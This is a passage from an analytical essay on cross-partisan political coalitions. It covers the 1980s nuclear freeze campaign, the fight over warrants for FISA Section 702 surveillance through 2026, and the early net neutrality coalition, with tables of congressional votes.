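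Congress held up money for producing the MX missile in December 1982. Cockburn and Ridgeway (1983), in *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan*, credit the freeze movement with this and call it the first successful revolt against a major weapons program in American history. The movement probably made the vote easier, but the MX already faced opposition over how to base it. In March 1982, a Senate subcommittee had voted 9 to 0 against funding production until the administration found a suitable way to do so. Lowenthal and Freedman describe that dispute as unrelated to the freeze.

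Kennedy had attached his amendment to a must-pass bill on the debt ceiling, mainly to put senators on record before an election year. The campaign's leaders understood the weakness of a symbolic vote, and in December 1983 the campaign asked Congress to cut off money for testing warheads and for testing and deploying new missiles, provided the Soviet Union stopped too. Members who had voted for both the freeze and the MX now had to choose, and according to the National Academies, the number of freeze supporters in Congress fell.

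### Who joined and who stayed out

The freeze campaign began on the left, led by pacifists and longtime critics of military spending. The Republicans Hatfield and Conte sponsored the freeze in Congress, and voters of both parties supported it. But this support resembled ordinary bipartisanship more than a left-right coalition, because the main conservative organizations stayed out or fought the freeze. Phyllis Schlafly, a prominent conservative activist, called it anti-American and offered to help the White House lobby against it. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, published critiques of it. Nearly every large religious body in the country supported the freeze except the fundamentalist churches.

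The Catholic bishops came closest to being partners from the other side. They opposed abortion, as Reagan did, and Catholics who usually voted Democratic had helped elect him in 1980. In November 1982 the bishops met to debate a pastoral letter that condemned the arms race and rejected talk of winnable nuclear war. Joseph Bernardin, an archbishop who favored the freeze, treated abortion, poverty and disarmament as parts of one commitment to life. That argument caused trouble for Representative Henry Hyde, whose Democratic challenger in 1982 told voters that a man who opposed an immediate freeze was not truly "pro-life."

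Many conservative Catholics disagreed with the bishops. The *National Catholic Register* objected to putting the freeze ahead of abortion, and one of its contributing editors said that abortions happened every minute, while nuclear war had killed nobody since 1945. An anonymous memo that circulated in the administration in December 1982 advised Reagan to exploit this division by emphasizing his opposition to abortion, so that Catholics would argue with their bishops about abortion instead of missiles.

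Evangelicals were divided too. Billy Graham, the best-known preacher in the country and a friend of Reagan's, often spoke in favor of the freeze. Jerry Falwell, whose Moral Majority had supported Reagan in 1980, bought newspaper advertisements against "freezeniks" and said that defeating them mattered more than abortion or school prayer. Ordinary evangelicals seem to have been closer to Graham. Maar cites a Gallup poll in which they favored a freeze by more than three to one. But Falwell had an organization that worked in elections, and Graham brought none to the campaign. When Graham attended a disarmament conference in Moscow in 1982, other prominent evangelicals publicly said that the Soviet government had used him.

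The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, did not back the freeze until 1983. It had declined to endorse the California measure in 1982 because it wanted the Senate to ratify SALT II, an existing arms treaty, first. By the time it joined, most of the Democratic coalition, the largest churches and a minority of Republican legislators supported the campaign, but still no major organization on the political right did.

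### Reagan's counter-offers and the 1984 election

Reagan tried to discredit the campaign as well as compete with it. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, had called for a freeze in May 1982. In November Reagan said "foreign agents" had helped instigate the American movement. The chairman of the House Intelligence Committee replied that FBI and CIA officials had found no evidence that the Soviets directed or manipulated it, and the FBI's declassified report said the same in March 1983. That month Reagan warned a convention of evangelicals against the freeze in the speech in which he called the Soviet Union an evil empire.

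Reagan's advisers thought attacking the freeze's supporters directly could backfire. An April 1982 White House memo warned against deriding them, because their beliefs might rest on strong moral convictions. It recommended working through the press and friendly think tanks instead. Reagan began saying that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought, and that he was on the side of those who protested against nuclear war.

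In May 1982 Reagan proposed the Strategic Arms Reduction Talks (START) to the Soviet Union, with a first stage that would cut ballistic missile warheads by at least a third. He could now argue that he wanted fewer weapons, while the freeze would only stop the increase. Critics suspected that he had designed the offer so that the Soviets would refuse it, because it limited warheads on land-based missiles, where the Soviets were strongest.

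His second proposal was the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research program to develop a shield against nuclear missiles. Reagan announced it on March 23, 1983, while the House was still debating the freeze. Edward Teller, a physicist who had helped develop the hydrogen bomb, had recommended missile defense to him the previous July as an effective answer to the freeze. A writer at the Heritage Foundation had predicted that a space-based defense would turn the movement "inside out." These allies hoped missile defense would weaken the freeze movement, but their statements don't prove that Reagan had the same motive. He disliked nuclear weapons himself, and the plan surprised his secretary of state.

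In September 1983, the Soviet Union shot down a South Korean airliner, which made it harder to win support for any agreement with Moscow. Maar thinks support for the freeze began to fade around then. News coverage of the freeze fell after 1983.

Democrats made the freeze part of their platform in 1984, which tied it more closely to one party. As a first step toward a full freeze, the platform promised a temporary halt to several kinds of testing and deployment, as long as the Soviets did the same. Walter Mondale, the presidential nominee, was a longtime supporter but never made arms control a defining issue of the election. Reagan won easily, so many people who favored a freeze must have voted for him anyway.

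Parts of the campaign's agenda lasted longer as Democratic policy. In 1986 the House voted 268 to 148 to urge Reagan to seek ratification of two nuclear testing treaties and resume talks on a complete test ban. The Los Angeles Times' *House Urges Ratification of Nuclear Test Pacts* called it a party-line vote. A year later the freeze campaign merged with SANE, a peace group founded in 1957. The combined organization still exists as Peace Action.

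### The dispute over its influence

In his 1990 history of the campaign, David Meyer stresses that it was absorbed into ordinary politics. Much of the record fits this account. Senators turned Forsberg's demand into a resolution about "when and how," representatives added exceptions, and a party put what was left into its platform. The activists ended up in an established peace organization. But absorption explains how a movement ends better than it explains what happened to policy. Maar, who also blames politicians for diluting the freeze, counts Meyer's book among the works that consider the movement effective.

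Wittner makes the bolder claim that the movement, with its allies abroad, pushed Reagan toward the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated an entire class of American and Soviet missiles. Wittner's evidence is strongest for a change in Reagan's language. On April 17, 1982, five weeks after Kennedy and Hatfield introduced their resolution, Reagan said publicly for the first time that a nuclear war could not be won. White House memos that Maar found show officials worrying about the campaign that month. Robert McFarlane, later Reagan's national security adviser, told Wittner that the administration had considered the campaign a serious threat to the weapons program and possibly to the 1984 election.

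There is some evidence that the pressure also affected policy. George Shultz, Reagan's secretary of state, wrote in his memoirs that Reagan told him in the fall of 1983 that if arms control remained an issue, perhaps he should propose to the Soviet leader that they eliminate all nuclear weapons. The remark suggests that Reagan had public opinion in mind, but he already wanted to eliminate the weapons. Several biographers trace his later diplomacy to his own hatred of nuclear weapons. Maar answers that they ignore domestic politics, and that Reagan usually left the details of nuclear policy to advisers who detested arms control. Both Reagan's convictions and public pressure could have mattered, since a president with private doubts about nuclear weapons may act on them sooner when voters are alarmed.

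The INF Treaty is harder to credit to the American campaign. Its central idea, the "zero option," was that the Soviet Union would scrap its medium-range missiles and the United States would not deploy its own in Europe. Wittner argued that public opposition brought Reagan around to this idea, according to a Wilson Center summary of his talk. But Reagan proposed it in November 1981, four months before the freeze reached Congress and seven months before the New York rally. The protests that mattered at that point were mostly European. Reagan recalled that his first secretary of state wanted early talks partly because of opinion in West Germany and neighboring countries, according to History News Network.

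The treaty also needed a Soviet leader willing to sign it. Mikhail Gorbachev took power in March 1985, after the freeze campaign had passed its peak. He later credited antiwar organizations, doctors and scientists with influencing his thinking, and he met leaders of the freeze campaign. That supports Wittner's argument about the worldwide movement, but it doesn't show how much the American campaign mattered compared with the European protests or Gorbachev's other reasons for wanting an agreement.

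The INF Treaty was also not what Forsberg had asked for. A freeze would have kept the American missiles out of Europe but left the Soviet ones there until a later round of negotiations. Warrior Maven's *China's Nuclear Weapons Explosion* argues that a freeze would have made the treaty impossible, because the United States would have had no missiles there to trade for the Soviet ones. Freeze supporters always intended reductions to follow, so "impossible" is too strong, but the United States would have had less to offer in return.

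Wittner writes that the campaign had achieved its objectives by the early 1990s, since both countries had stopped testing, developing and deploying nuclear weapons. The Foreign Policy Association disagrees, arguing that Reagan weakened the peace movement by embracing disarmament, and that people lost sight of the narrower goal of halting production of the weapons and the materials for them. Forsberg had included that goal in her first proposal, but the two governments never signed the comprehensive freeze she wanted.

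## Surveillance reform, 2001–2026

Unlike the freeze campaign, the coalition against warrantless surveillance has survived several changes of party in the White House, including four since 2001. In 2026 its members helped block the renewal of Section 702, which then lapsed for more than a few hours for the first time. They still haven't won their main demand, that the FBI get a judge's approval before searching the program's data for an American's messages.

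The alliance began with few conservatives. Only three House Republicans voted against the Patriot Act, which expanded surveillance powers six weeks after the September 11 attacks. By 2005, when parts of the law were due to expire, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and conservative groups, including Americans for Tax Reform, were campaigning together to narrow it.

### How the program reaches Americans

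After the attacks, the Bush administration also began collecting international communications without going through the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which Congress had created in 1978 to approve such spying. The program became public in 2005. The administration then asked the court for permission, but in May 2007 the court insisted on judging each target itself. Officials told Congress that individual orders took too many resources and left a gap in intelligence, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025). Congress passed a temporary law that August and Section 702 in July 2008.

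Under Section 702, the court approves general rules for surveillance rather than individual targets. Once a year, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence send it a certification with rules for choosing targets and for storing and searching what the agencies collect. If the court approves, the government can order American phone, email and cloud companies to hand over the communications of the foreigners it selects. The government had 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Every target must be a foreigner whom the agencies believe to be abroad, but when an American writes to one, both sides of the exchange go into the database.

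FBI staff can then search the database for that American by name, phone number or email address. The agencies call this a query. A supervisor or an FBI attorney usually has to approve the query, but a judge does not. Civil libertarians object because the FBI would need a warrant to get the same messages from the American's own email provider.

Both left and right have reason to feel threatened. Between 2020 and early 2022, the FBI ran more than 278,000 searches that broke the rules, according to *FBI Section 702 query violations*. Locke Step's opinion essay *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill* recounts that the subjects of improper searches included people arrested during the George Floyd protests, suspects in the January 6 attack on the Capitol, and 19,000 donors to one congressional campaign.

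A warrant requirement would apply when the FBI wants to search data it already has for information about an American. An agent would have to persuade a judge that there was probable cause, though reform bills generally make exceptions for emergencies. The requirement would not limit the collection of foreigners' messages or otherwise protect foreigners.

### The argument over a warrant

Intelligence officials reply that reading the messages is not a new search, because the government has already obtained them lawfully. *Section 702*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares them to tax returns, which the FBI can get from the tax authorities without a warrant when it investigates fraud. It also says the surveillance court has held four times that a query is not a separate event under the Fourth Amendment, which protects Americans from unreasonable searches. The Center for Ethics and the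 Rule of Law argues that calling the program "warrantless" is like calling a microwave oven "unlicensed", since the law requires no license for one.

Officials also object that agents often search early in an investigation, to find out whether an American is a suspect or the victim of a foreign hacker, when they may not have probable cause. Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency (NSA), told Congress in January 2026 that requiring a second approval for information the agencies already have would be a mistake, especially in cases of terrorism or espionage.

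Defenders of Section 702 often mention that it contributes to more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing. That is a good argument for keeping the program but a weaker one against requiring a warrant, because the figure covers everything the agencies collect under Section 702, and the dispute is about searching that data for information about Americans.

The tax comparison has a weakness too, because an American who emails a foreign target, unlike a taxpayer filing a return, does not knowingly send the message to the government. Other courts have also been less certain than the surveillance court that the government can run a query without separate justification. A federal appeals court ruled in 2019 that a query is a separate Fourth Amendment event. When the case went back to a trial judge in Brooklyn, she found that the FBI had violated the amendment by searching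 for one US resident's messages without a warrant, but she still allowed the evidence.

The two sides disagree about how far the FBI has reformed itself. Its own count of searches for Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, and Kash Patel, its director, puts compliance with the rules above 99 percent. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center, a legal advocacy group, testified in January that the FBI doesn't track all its searches, so the true number may be much higher (Goitein 2026). Homeland Security Newswire reports that the surveillance court criticized agencies for using filters to pull up Americans' messages without recording the searches as queries. Even if the official count is right, it helps the reformers, because judges could handle a few thousand applications a year much more easily than the hundreds of thousands the FBI would once have sent them.

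Some conservatives doubt that requiring a judge's approval would help. The FBI wiretapped Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser, under another part of the law that already required a judge's order, and its applications contained 17 significant errors and omissions. Locke Step answers that an inspector general could find those errors only because the FBI had filed sworn applications, which could be checked.

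### The votes from Obama to Biden

One House Republican voted against Section 702 in 2008, and seven voted against renewing it in 2012, when Barack Obama was president. Republican opposition grew after June 2013, when Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, revealed that the agency was collecting records of nearly all Americans' phone calls. The agency ran that program under Section 215 of the Patriot Act rather than Section 702, and collected the numbers people dialed but not what they said.

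Justin Amash, a libertarian Republican, and John Conyers, a liberal Democrat, both from Michigan, tried to stop it with an amendment to a defense spending bill that July. The amendment would have barred the NSA from spending money on a court order for records under Section 215 unless the order was limited to people under investigation. It lost by 12 votes. The first row of the table shows how each party voted, as recorded in Common Dreams' *US Congress Embraces Both NSA Spying and Endless Wars* (2013).

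| Date | Proposal in the House | President | Republicans | Democrats | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2013 | Amash–Conyers limit on phone records | Obama | 94–134 | 111–83 | Failed, 205–217 |
| June 2014 | No money for warrantless Section 702 searches for Americans | Obama | 135–94 | 158–29 | Passed, 293–123 |
| May 2015 | USA FREEDOM Act | Obama | 196–47 | 142–41 | Passed, 338–88 |
| January 2018 | Warrant for Section 702 searches | Trump | 58–178 | 125–55 | Failed, 183–233 |
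| April 2024 | Warrant for Section 702 searches | Biden | 128–86 | 84–126 | Failed, 212–212 |

Before the 2013 vote, House leaders gave members an amendment that was easier to support. Mike Pompeo, a Kansas Republican, offered it to confirm that the NSA could not target Americans under Section 702 or store the contents of their calls under Section 215. Neither restriction was in dispute. The debate in the Congressional Record's *Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2014* (2013) shows that members of the coalition understood the amendment's purpose. Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, called it a fig leaf, while her colleague Jerrold Nadler planned to vote for it because it did no harm. The House passed it overwhelmingly.

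The House approved a version of the warrant requirement by a wide margin in 2014, although a Democratic administration opposed it. But the measure was attached to a spending bill, and House and Senate negotiators dropped it from the final law. The House passed it again in 2015 and rejected it in 2016, days after a gunman killed 49 people at a nightclub in Orlando.

The coalition's clearest success came in 2015, when Section 215 was about to expire. A federal appeals court had just ruled that the law did not authorize the phone records program. The program ran on court orders lasting about 90 days, so it would stop if the law expired. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, held up a short extension in the Senate, and Section 215 lapsed on June 1. The next day the Senate passed the USA FREEDOM Act by 67 to 32, which required the NSA to end its bulk collection. Phone companies would keep the records,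 and the NSA would need a court order for a specific person, number or account to get them. The act was a compromise, and Amash and Paul voted no because they thought it still allowed too much.

Section 702 came up for renewal in January 2018, under Donald Trump. Only 58 Republicans supported Amash's proposal for a warrant. Congress passed the renewal with a much narrower rule, which required a court order to read the results of some searches in criminal cases unrelated to national security. By 2023 the FBI had not applied for any of these orders.

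In 2024, under Joe Biden, 128 Republicans backed a warrant amendment from Andy Biggs, an Arizona Republican. The vote was a tie, which under House rules defeated the amendment. Speaker Mike Johnson voted no. The law that followed strengthened the FBI's internal controls and banned the collection of messages that merely mention a target. It also let the government demand help from many more kinds of companies and collect information on drug trafficking. Republican holdouts had also got the law's term cut from five years to two by blocking an earlier version.

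### April 2026: the warrant holdouts

The two years ended in April 2026, with Trump back in office and asking for 18 more months without changes. Republicans could lose only two of their own votes if every Democrat voted no.

Johnson first tried a five-year renewal with what he called a warrant requirement. Jamie Raskin, a Maryland Democrat, pointed out that under its wording the FBI "may" seek a warrant, as it already could, but did not have to. Thomas Massie called it a placebo. The House rejected the plan 200 to 220 in the early hours of April 17, with 12 Republicans against, according to the Washington Examiner's *The weekslong FISA battle that ended in an overnight defeat* (2026). Some of the 12 thought it did too little for privacy, while others, from the Intelligence Committee, wanted no changes. Less than an hour later, 20 Republicans helped block Trump's 18-month version in a procedural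 vote, 197 to 228. Congress then extended the law to April 30, with the Senate agreeing by voice vote (Michigan Public 2026).

On April 29 the House passed a three-year renewal by 235 to 191. Forty-two Democrats voted for it and 22 Republicans against, according to KIOS's *House extends a controversial spy tool*. The bill had no warrant requirement, but FBI attorneys would have to approve searches for Americans, agents would have to justify each search in writing, and deliberate misuse could bring five years in prison.

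To win over Republican holdouts, Johnson had added a ban on a central bank digital currency, a digital dollar that the Federal Reserve might one day issue. Some conservatives feared such a currency would let the government watch what people buy. The ban helped Johnson in the House by giving some privacy-minded Republicans a reason to vote for the renewal without a warrant requirement. But it also helped to prevent the renewal in the Senate, where John Thune, the Republican leader, had repeatedly said the ban could not pass. KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026) reports that the Senate instead sent back a stopgap lasting until June 12.

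### June 2026: Bill Pulte and the lapse

At the start of June, Tom Cotton, the Republican chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, seemed to have the support of Mark Warner, its senior Democrat, for a three-year renewal. On June 2 Trump chose Bill Pulte, the housing regulator, as acting director of national intelligence. Pulte had no intelligence experience and had referred several people Trump regarded as enemies to the Justice Department over alleged mortgage fraud. Warner said Pulte had already used confidential information as a weapon.

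The Senate voted 52 to 47 on June 5 against taking up the renewal. Seven Republicans voted no: Josh Hawley, John Kennedy, Mike Lee, Rand Paul, Eric Schmitt, Rick Scott and Tommy Tuberville (Roll Call 2026, *FISA reauthorization stalls in early-morning Senate vote*). John Fetterman of Pennsylvania was the only Democrat to vote yes. Lee explained his vote by saying, "No warrant to protect Americans? No FISA" (CBS News 2026, *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears*).

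Six days later the House rejected a three-week extension by 198 to 218, and the law lapsed on June 12. Seven Democrats voted for the extension and 19 Republicans voted against it. Some of those Republicans wanted a warrant requirement, but others wanted the Senate to pass the three-year bill instead, according to the Washington Examiner's *House votes down FISA patch, risking first-ever lapse*.

The vote totals help separate the two causes. In April the Republican holdouts decided the outcome, because either version would have survived if they had stayed with their party. The outcome in June did not depend on them. The House extension needed two-thirds, so it would have fallen about 60 votes short even with all 19 holdouts. In the Senate, the seven holdouts would have brought the yes votes to 54, enough to start debate but not the 60 normally needed to end it.

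That makes Pulte's selection the more likely cause of the lapse itself. Axios' *House rejects last-ditch FISA extension ahead of Friday deadline* (2026) reports that Republicans were close to a bipartisan deal on a longer renewal before he was selected. But the deadline fell in June only because the holdouts had blocked longer extensions in April. The final vote looked like ends-against-the-middle voting, but much of the Democratic center also voted no.

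### Why the lapse did not stop the surveillance

If Section 702 expires, the 2008 law that created it keeps existing court orders and instructions to companies in effect until their own end dates. The surveillance court had approved a new one-year certification in March 2026, and the Brennan Center calculates that it runs until March 17, 2027.

Before the lapse, Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, warned that nobody had tested this theory in court. Rick Crawford, the Republican chairman, feared that companies would lose their legal protection for cooperating. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) gives reasons to doubt both warnings. The transition rules preserve the companies' protection from lawsuits. In 2008, the surveillance court relied on similar wording to enforce an instruction issued under an earlier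 law that had expired. A company could still challenge an order, so some risk remained.

In November Jay Clayton, by then the director of national intelligence, testified that the lapse had not caused a substantial drop in collection. He still wanted a prompt renewal in case companies began refusing to cooperate. The program's critics had stopped its renewal, but the government would lose very little for nine months. That made it easier for Congress to wait and weakened the threat that was supposed to force a deal.

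### The defense bill

Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, which changed who wanted to renew Section 702 quickly. Himes, who expected to become chairman, urged Republicans to renew it before January because, he said, "it's going to be a very different 702" afterward. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told Politico of a plan to add the renewal to the annual defense authorization. The attorney general, the CIA director and Clayton asked Congress to act by December 9.

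Congress had used the same method in late 2023, when it could not agree on a renewal and extended Section 702 to April 2024 through that year's defense bill, as the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 Sunset, Authorization, and Potential Extension* (2024) notes. The ACLU, the Brennan Center and the other groups that opposed a repeat in 2026 also wanted to stop the government from buying Americans' data from commercial brokers. The senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee opposed the addition, according to Banner and Backbone, and Richard Durbin, the senior Democrat on Senate Judiciary, thought a renewal that year was unrealistic.

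The question was still open in early December. Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA* reported that negotiators were finishing the defense bill and that leaders might combine it with a government funding bill, which would make any renewal in it even harder to vote against.

### Who changed sides with the White House

Jim Jordan, the Ohio Republican who chairs the House Judiciary Committee, made the most visible reversal. He had voted against the 2024 renewal, and a few months before April 2026 he still called a warrant "fundamental". Roll Call reports that when the Trump administration asked for an extension without changes, Jordan became one of the extension's main advocates. He argued that the 2024 reforms had worked and that the war in Iran made a lapse dangerous. He may have been sincere, but he was still asking for a warrant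 after the reforms had been in force for more than a year. Trump and Patel had also dropped their own calls for reform.

Democrats moved the other way. Some who had voted for the 2024 law now opposed renewing it unchanged because they did not trust the administration with the data. They said the administration had dismantled the bodies meant to oversee it. The House votes on renewal show how large the shift was.

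| Renewal vote | President | Republicans against | Democrats in favor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2018 | Trump | 45 | 65 | Passed, 256–164 |
| April 2024 | Biden | 88 | 147 | Passed, 273–147 |
| April 29, 2026 | Trump | 22 | 42 | Passed, 235–191 |
| June 11, 2026 | Trump | 19 | 7 | Failed, 198–218 |

Between 2024 and April 2026, Republican opposition in the House fell by three-quarters and Democratic support fell by more than two-thirds. Trump's choice of Pulte cannot explain these changes, because it came later. The comparison is imperfect because the bills differed and the House had new members. Democratic support fell further in June, to seven members. That drop is a better measure of the reaction to Pulte, though the April bill also contained reforms that the June extension lacked.

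A smaller group has kept the same position through these swings. Massie opposed renewal under both Biden and Trump. Lee and Durbin wrote a joint article arguing for a warrant requirement in April 2026, while Lee's party held the White House. Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, has pressed for surveillance limits under every president since Bush.

### What the expiry dates achieved

Without expiry dates, this smaller group would have had little to bargain with. Leaders could have ignored it for years, as they did after dropping the 2014 amendment. It got votes in 2018 and 2024 because a deadline was approaching, and in 2024 it won a shorter renewal, which brought the next deadline forward by three years. Deadlines also allowed the coalition to replace members who left, because each renewal came under a different president and the party out of power had new reasons for suspicion. Section 215 expired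 in 2020 after Congress failed to agree on a renewal, and Congress has not restored it.

That turnover also helps to explain why the coalition has rarely won its main demand. Under Biden, 128 Republicans voted for a warrant requirement, and under Trump, 125 Democrats did. Together they would make 253 votes, well over a majority, but each party supplied its larger number while the other party's president was in office. Large numbers from both parties did vote together for a warrant requirement in 2014, a year after Snowden's disclosures, but that proposal was a one-year spending restriction that negotiators could quietly remove.

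Congress can also get around a deadline more easily for Section 702 than it could for the phone records program. It can pass a short extension, attach one to the defense bill, or rely on a court order that lasts a year. Each option lets the program's defenders avoid choosing between a warrant requirement and a shutdown.

That choice could become unavoidable in March 2027. The new Democratic majorities could schedule a vote on a warrant requirement, but Trump could veto the bill, and the votes of 2026 suggest that few Republicans would help override him. If Congress passes nothing, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target, based on probable cause. In June 2026 Republican senators Cotton and Charles Grassley, who chaired the Judiciary Committee, asked the administration to draft, if necessary, an executive order authorizing surveillance to fill the gap.

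## Net neutrality: from consumer cause to party-line issue

Net neutrality is the principle that an internet provider such as Comcast or AT&T should carry all lawful traffic on equal terms. Under this principle, the provider can't block a website, slow it down, or charge it for faster delivery. In April 2006 Gun Owners of America and the liberal group MoveOn helped found a coalition to write the principle into law, and the Christian Coalition came out in support in May. Gun Owners of America left 19 months into Barack Obama's presidency, the first to begin after the coalition was founded, whereas the surveillance coalition has kept members in both parties through several presidencies.

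### Two ways to classify an internet provider

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates phone, cable and internet companies. It has five members, no more than three from one party, and the president chooses the chair. Its majority therefore usually changes when the presidency changes party.

How much the FCC can demand of an internet provider depends on which of two definitions in the Telecommunications Act of 1996 its service meets, as the Sixth Circuit explained in *In re MCP No. 185* (2025). A "telecommunications service" carries information of the customer's choosing without changing it. An "information service" lets customers retrieve, store or process information. A company that sells a telecommunications service is a common carrier, like a railroad, under Title II of the Communications Act. It must charge reasonable rates, treat customers equally and let other networks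 connect to its own. A company that sells only an information service has none of these duties.

Broadband has features of both a telecommunications service and an information service. A provider delivers a film from Netflix unchanged, as a phone company delivers a call, but it also gives the customer a way to find and use information. In 2002 the FCC classified cable broadband as an information service, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision in 2005. The FCC then classified the phone companies' broadband the same way.

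Two events in 2005 made this seem urgent to people outside the industry. A small phone company in North Carolina, Madison River, blocked its customers from using Vonage, an internet calling service, until the FCC made it stop. Then Edward Whitacre, who ran the phone company SBC (soon renamed AT&T), complained to *Business Week* about Google and other internet companies, asking why they should "be allowed to use my pipes."

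### The SavetheInternet coalition

The coalition began its public campaign with a national conference call on April 24, 2006, according to eWeek's *Coalition Sounds Off on Net Neutrality Legislation* (2006). The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Charities urged to monitor Congress internet debate* describes how Free Press, a media-policy group with foundation funding, coordinated more than 700 member organizations. By June the campaign had collected over a million signatures, and Joan Blades, a founder of MoveOn, appeared at a press conference with Michele Combs of the Christian Coalition. Common Dreams (2010) recounts that Blades had proposed working together when the Christian Coalition was lobbying but had said nothing in public.

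The coalition's members feared the same companies for different reasons. MoveOn warned that AT&T could choose which websites opened easily. Roberta Combs, the Christian Coalition's president, imagined that a cable company whose directors supported abortion rights might slow down an anti-abortion website. Gun Owners of America worried that AOL and others would block messages about gun rights. Its spokesman, Craig Fields, also made a free-market argument. He wrote in *What the Misguided Have Missed Regarding Network Neutrality* that real competition would make the rules unnecessary, but that the government was already setting the terms for a handful of companies.

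Most of the organized right disagreed. A week after the launch, FreedomWorks (2006) led conservative groups in a letter telling House members that net neutrality would begin government regulation of the internet. The Cato Institute and the American Conservative Union also opposed net neutrality. Other opponents argued that providers would invest less in their networks if they couldn't charge websites for priority. Some engineers, including the internet pioneers Robert Kahn and David Farber, thought the rules could prevent useful improvements.

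The coalition also had wealthy business allies, Yandle's "bootleggers". Google, Amazon, eBay and Microsoft supported net neutrality and stood to pay more without it. But their opponents outspent them. Hart (2007), in the conference paper *Democracy in the Age of the Internet*, reports that phone and cable interests spent about $42 million on telecommunications reform in the first half of 2006, while internet companies spent about $9 million. Some of that money concerned other parts of the bill then before Congress, which would have made it easier for phone companies to sell television.

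### The votes of 2006

The coalition's best result in the House came on May 25, when the Judiciary Committee approved a net neutrality bill by 20 votes to 13, with six Republicans joining all 14 Democrats. James Sensenbrenner, a Wisconsin Republican, sponsored the bill with John Conyers, the Michigan Democrat who later worked with Justin Amash on phone records. But Republican support for net neutrality may have been weaker than the vote suggests, because the committee was also defending its jurisdiction. A rival committee's bill would have given the FCC some power over competition that Judiciary wanted to leave to the Justice Department.

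The House never voted on the Judiciary bill. On June 8 it considered an amendment by Edward Markey, who had sponsored the nuclear freeze resolution, to add net neutrality to the larger telecommunications bill. Only 11 Republicans voted for the amendment and 211 voted against it. The Democrats were less united, with 58 voting no. Three weeks later, Olympia Snowe of Maine was the only Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee to support a similar amendment, which failed on an 11–11 tie.

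The coalition lost both votes but still stopped the bill. Ron Wyden, the Oregon Democrat, announced that he would block it because it lacked net neutrality protections, and its sponsor did not have the 60 votes to overcome him. The coalition's other gain came in December 2006, when AT&T promised to run a neutral network for two years so that regulators would approve its merger with BellSouth.

### When the conservative groups left

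By February 2007 every major Democratic presidential candidate had endorsed net neutrality, according to AlterNet's *Oppose net neutrality at your peril* (2007). Twelve conservative groups began lobbying against it in March 2008, while the Christian Coalition still supported it, Christianity Today's *Net neutrality divides Christian conservative groups* reported.

The coalition's demand changed after a federal appeals court ruled in April 2010 that the FCC had lacked authority to punish Comcast for interfering with file-sharing traffic. Later that month the coalition delivered nearly 250,000 signatures asking the FCC to reclassify broadband under Title II (Free Press' *250,000 People Ask the FCC to Save the Internet* (2010)). In July, 35 Tea Party groups accused the commission of pursuing "a massive regulatory regime."

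Gun Owners of America left in August 2010, after the conservative blog RedState asked why it belonged to a coalition with MoveOn, the ACLU and the community-organizing group ACORN. Its spokesman, Erich Pratt, told The Hill that the group had joined because it was concerned about companies blocking gun-rights messages, but that the issue had since become "one of government control of the Internet" (*Net-neutrality group challenged by ties to MoveOn.Org, ACORN*). The Christian Coalition was still a member that August, and it is unclear whether or when it formally left.

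Pratt's explanation and RedState's criticism are hard to separate. Title II was a new demand, and a group could reasonably support a simple ban on blocking but oppose utility regulation. But Gun Owners of America had known about MoveOn from the start. In 2006 Fields had presented the two groups' agreement as evidence that Congress was doing something "basically un-American" (E-Commerce Times' *Coalition Calls on Congress to Save Internet*). By 2010, with a Democrat as president and an election approaching, the same partners had become embarrassing.

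### From the 2010 order to Obama's statement

On December 21, 2010, the FCC's three Democrats outvoted its two Republicans to adopt net neutrality rules without using Title II. The rules barred providers from blocking lawful websites and, on home connections, from unreasonably discriminating among traffic. The House voted 240 to 179 to cancel the rules in April 2011, but the Senate refused that November in a party-line vote.

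| Date | Question | President | Republicans siding with net neutrality | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2006 | House: add net neutrality to a telecommunications bill | Bush | 11 | Failed, 152–269 |
| June 2006 | Senate committee: add net neutrality to the Senate's version | Bush | 1 | Failed, 11–11 |
| November 2011 | Senate: cancel the 2010 rules | Obama | 0 | Failed, 46–52 |
| May 2018 | Senate: undo the 2017 repeal | Trump | 3 | Passed, 52–47 |
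| April 2019 | House: restore the 2015 rules by law | Trump | 1 | Passed, 232–190 |

Congress had therefore divided by party at least three years before President Obama's best-known intervention, in November 2014. That January, an appeals court had struck down most of the 2010 rules, holding that the FCC could impose such requirements only on common carriers. The commission could either classify broadband providers as common carriers under Title II or adopt much weaker rules. On November 10, six days after Republicans won the Senate, Obama urged it to choose Title II but not to regulate prices.

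Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican, called net neutrality "Obamacare for the Internet" the same day. Donald Trump, then a businessman, wrote that it would target conservative media, which was nearly the opposite of what the Christian Coalition had feared in 2006. Cruz's comparison linked an obscure regulation to a law Republican voters already disliked, but it can't explain why 211 House Republicans had voted against net neutrality eight years earlier.

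The table also shows that Republican support was already low in 2006, when about 5 percent of House Republicans who voted in June backed the Markey amendment. In 2018, three of the Senate's 51 Republicans voted to undo the repeal. Democrats changed more. Nearly three in ten House Democrats who voted had opposed the Markey amendment, but no Democratic senator voted against net neutrality in 2011 or 2018.

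### Reversals at the FCC

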